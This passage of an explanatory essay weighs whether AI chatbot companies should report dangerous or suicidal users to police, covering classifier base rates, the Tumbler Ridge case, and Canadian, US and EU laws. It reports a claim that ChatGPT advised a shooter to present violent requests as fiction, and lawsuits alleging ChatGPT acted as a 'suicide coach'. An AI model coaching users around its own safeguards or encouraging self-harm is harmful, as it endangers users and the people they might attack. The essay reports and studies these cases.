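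Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of people asked beforehand thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not paying.

Even if the larger number is correct, OpenAI was not necessarily right to stay silent. If one in 2,000 accounts belongs to a killer, the decision rule supports referral when preventing an attack outweighs about 2,000 needless police visits. Many people would accept that many visits to save eight lives. But a visit may not prevent the attack. If it does so only one time in ten, the attack has to be as bad as 20,000 needless visits to justify referral.

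Outsiders can't yet check how the account compared with others. OpenAI refused to give the chat history to British Columbia's government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company could answer part of the question without publishing anyone's messages. It could count the accounts that reviewers wanted to refer to police in 2025 but its leaders decided not to, and an independent body could check how many of their owners later faced charges for violence.

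### Suicide, psychosis and mania

Users in danger of harming themselves are far more common than attackers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimated how many weekly users showed signs of a crisis. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave at the time.

| Signs in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of users |
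|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably. For example, if the true share of suicidal users were 0.05%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 0.145% of all users, almost exactly the published share. About two-thirds of those flags would be false. For psychosis and mania, a false positive rate of 0.07% could produce the whole estimate. We don't know how OpenAI corrected for false flags, so we should treat the figures as rough.

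A later update from OpenAI describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The tests can show whether ChatGPT responds well to a person in crisis, but not how many people are in crisis.

If 0.15% is about right, finding these conversations is much easier than finding attackers. About 93% of the flags from the classifier in the billion-user example would be correct, compared with 0.09% for attackers, because suicidal users are 15,000 times as common.

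However, a classifier can judge a conversation correctly without predicting a death. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs to ChatGPT that week, they would be only about one in 900 of the 1.2 million users who did.

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty with much better data. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 17 studies with 64 prediction models and over 14 million participants. Most models classified people well overall, scoring at least 0.80 on a common index of accuracy. But for suicide deaths, the precision of most models was 1% or less. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for use across health systems.

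Ronald Kessler and colleagues argued in 2020 that low precision alone doesn't make a prediction useless. Doctors prescribe preventive drugs to many people who would never have had a heart attack, because the drugs are cheap and fairly safe. Whether a suicide prediction is good enough likewise depends on what someone does with it.

### Offering help and sending the police

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tested this on a large scale. Its REACH VET programme uses a statistical model to identify the patients at highest risk of suicide, and a clinician then reviews each patient's care and contacts them. A 2021 evaluation by John McCarthy and colleagues found that patients in the programme attended more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, though it did not find fewer deaths. Most of the patients selected would not have killed themselves that year, but an unnecessary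 call from their clinic did most of them little harm.

A chatbot that suggests a crisis line by mistake does even less harm, because the user can ignore the message and keep typing. By the decision rule, the company can send it on weak evidence, even if most recipients don't need it. A police visit, by contrast, can frighten a family, expose someone's illness to the neighbours or lead to forced hospital treatment, and an encounter between armed officers and a person in crisis can end in death.

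OpenAI has treated the two dangers differently for similar reasons. Under the policy Gizmodo described in 2025, ChatGPT tries to steer users who want to hurt themselves towards help, while conversations about harming others go to human reviewers, who can report them to the police.

There are several possible responses between showing the user a message and sending the police. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert if the system and trained reviewers detect acute distress. In April 2026, OpenAI was planning to let adults choose a trusted person to notify. A false alert to a parent is usually less harmful than a police visit, but it could be dangerous for a child whose parents are causing the distress. Letting adults choose their own contact avoids that problem because they consent beforehand.

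OpenAI announced another response in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Being cut off is a nuisance for a novelist, but a lonely person describing rage at a violent partner could lose the only conversation they were willing to have.

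### What laws and bills require

US law allows communications providers to disclose a conversation to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Canada's privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies. Neither provision requires a company to report, and The Next Web noted in April 2026 that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

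The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. Companies would also have to publish safety plans with statistics on flags and an assessment of how well their measures work. The bill relies on this transparency instead of requiring companies to report users to the police.

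In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The first US state laws on companion chatbots also focus on getting users help. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The CHAT Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require companies to tell parents immediately when a child's conversation with a companion chatbot involves suicidal thoughts.

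The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty to report dangerous users. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI uses. But it is unsettled how far a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so a company that doesn't look for dangerous users may have nothing to report.

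None of these laws and bills sets a minimum precision or a maximum false positive rate. California comes closest, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. A yearly count of crisis referrals won't show whether those methods work, because it includes mistaken referrals.

American judges may create a duty to warn the police before legislators do. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that victims' families, survivors, British Columbia and the local school district have filed 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that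 the company had no duty to warn the police.

Even for therapists, the duty in California is narrow. Under a later statute, they are liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist also judges a few dozen patients they know, so imposing the same duty on a company with a billion users would produce many more mistaken warnings, even if its reviewers judged each case equally well.

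### The case for a duty to report

The strongest reason for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one who knows about a planned attack. A user can describe an attack to a chatbot for weeks without a friend, teacher or doctor hearing of it. Under a voluntary policy, the company decides whether to pass this on, and, as The Next Web points out, it can change its policy whenever it likes. It also has an incentive to stay silent, because reporting users annoys its customers and it isn't liable for a shooting unless a court intervenes.

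A narrow duty to report could keep most of the 100,000 false flags in the example from reaching the police. It would apply only after trained reviewers had read the conversation and concluded that the danger was real. Such a duty would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's reviewers had seen signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to The Next Web. It would not require the company to scan more than it already does.

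If a reviewer's written opinion creates a legal duty, a cautious lawyer may want reviewers to write fewer opinions, or the company to employ fewer reviewers. Penalties for failing to report, by contrast, encourage companies to report more. Geist (2026) recalls that a 2021 Canadian proposal for monitoring and mandatory reporting drew criticism because it would have encouraged over-reporting and more surveillance of lawful speech. US companies' reports to NCMEC under threat of fines suggest this criticism had some merit.

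Bill C-34 might have this effect even without a duty to report. An *Epoch Times* opinion piece argues that the bill's unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would encourage companies to monitor chats more closely and disclose more of them to the police. More monitoring is plausible, but more disclosure is less clear, since a company could meet the bill's crisis duty by sending users to a helpline, and the bill forbids measures that unreasonably limit expression.

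### Writers, obsessive thoughts and lost confidences

Fiction makes it harder to decide whom to report, because a reviewer can't always tell a novel from a plan. Crime writers ask how a killer would get into a school, and attackers can pretend to be writers. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays a claim in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which did not describe its sources, that ChatGPT itself advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction. If that is true, a rule that excused fiction would have excused her requests. But ignoring claims of fiction altogether would make every thriller writer a suspect. Reviewers can look for other evidence, such as chapters of an actual book or questions about a real school.

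People seeking help may look even more suspicious than writers. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of stabbing their own child. The thoughts horrify them and are not a sign that they intend to do it. Yet a conversation about these thoughts mentions a victim and a weapon, two of the three details that OpenAI used to look for. A reviewer with clinical training might recognise the disorder, but a police officer who receives only two alarming sentences from the conversation probably won't.

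Such people might also stop talking to the chatbot. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had an on-screen character interview volunteers about personal matters. Volunteers who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid to disclose information about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. A chatbot loses some of that advantage once users know that reviewers and the police may see their conversations.

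Requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients may backfire. Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they introduced a duty to warn and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have kept violent thoughts to themselves, or therapists may have avoided asking about them. The 5% is shaky because it comes from a single study and homicide rates change for many other reasons, but it still weakens the assumption that more warnings must mean fewer deaths.

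The possible loss is large because so many people confide in chatbots. If a reporting policy made one in ten of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, it would no longer direct those 120,000 people towards help. It is uncertain how many of them would have benefited. Seven families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Any users it treated that way would have been safer confiding elsewhere.

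A company could reduce this effect by promising never to send the police because of suicidal thoughts alone, and by explaining which threats to others it reports. If it changed its reporting rules in one country several months before another, it could also measure the effect by comparing how often users in each mentioned suicidal or violent thoughts. A drop only in the first country would suggest that people there had begun to hold back.
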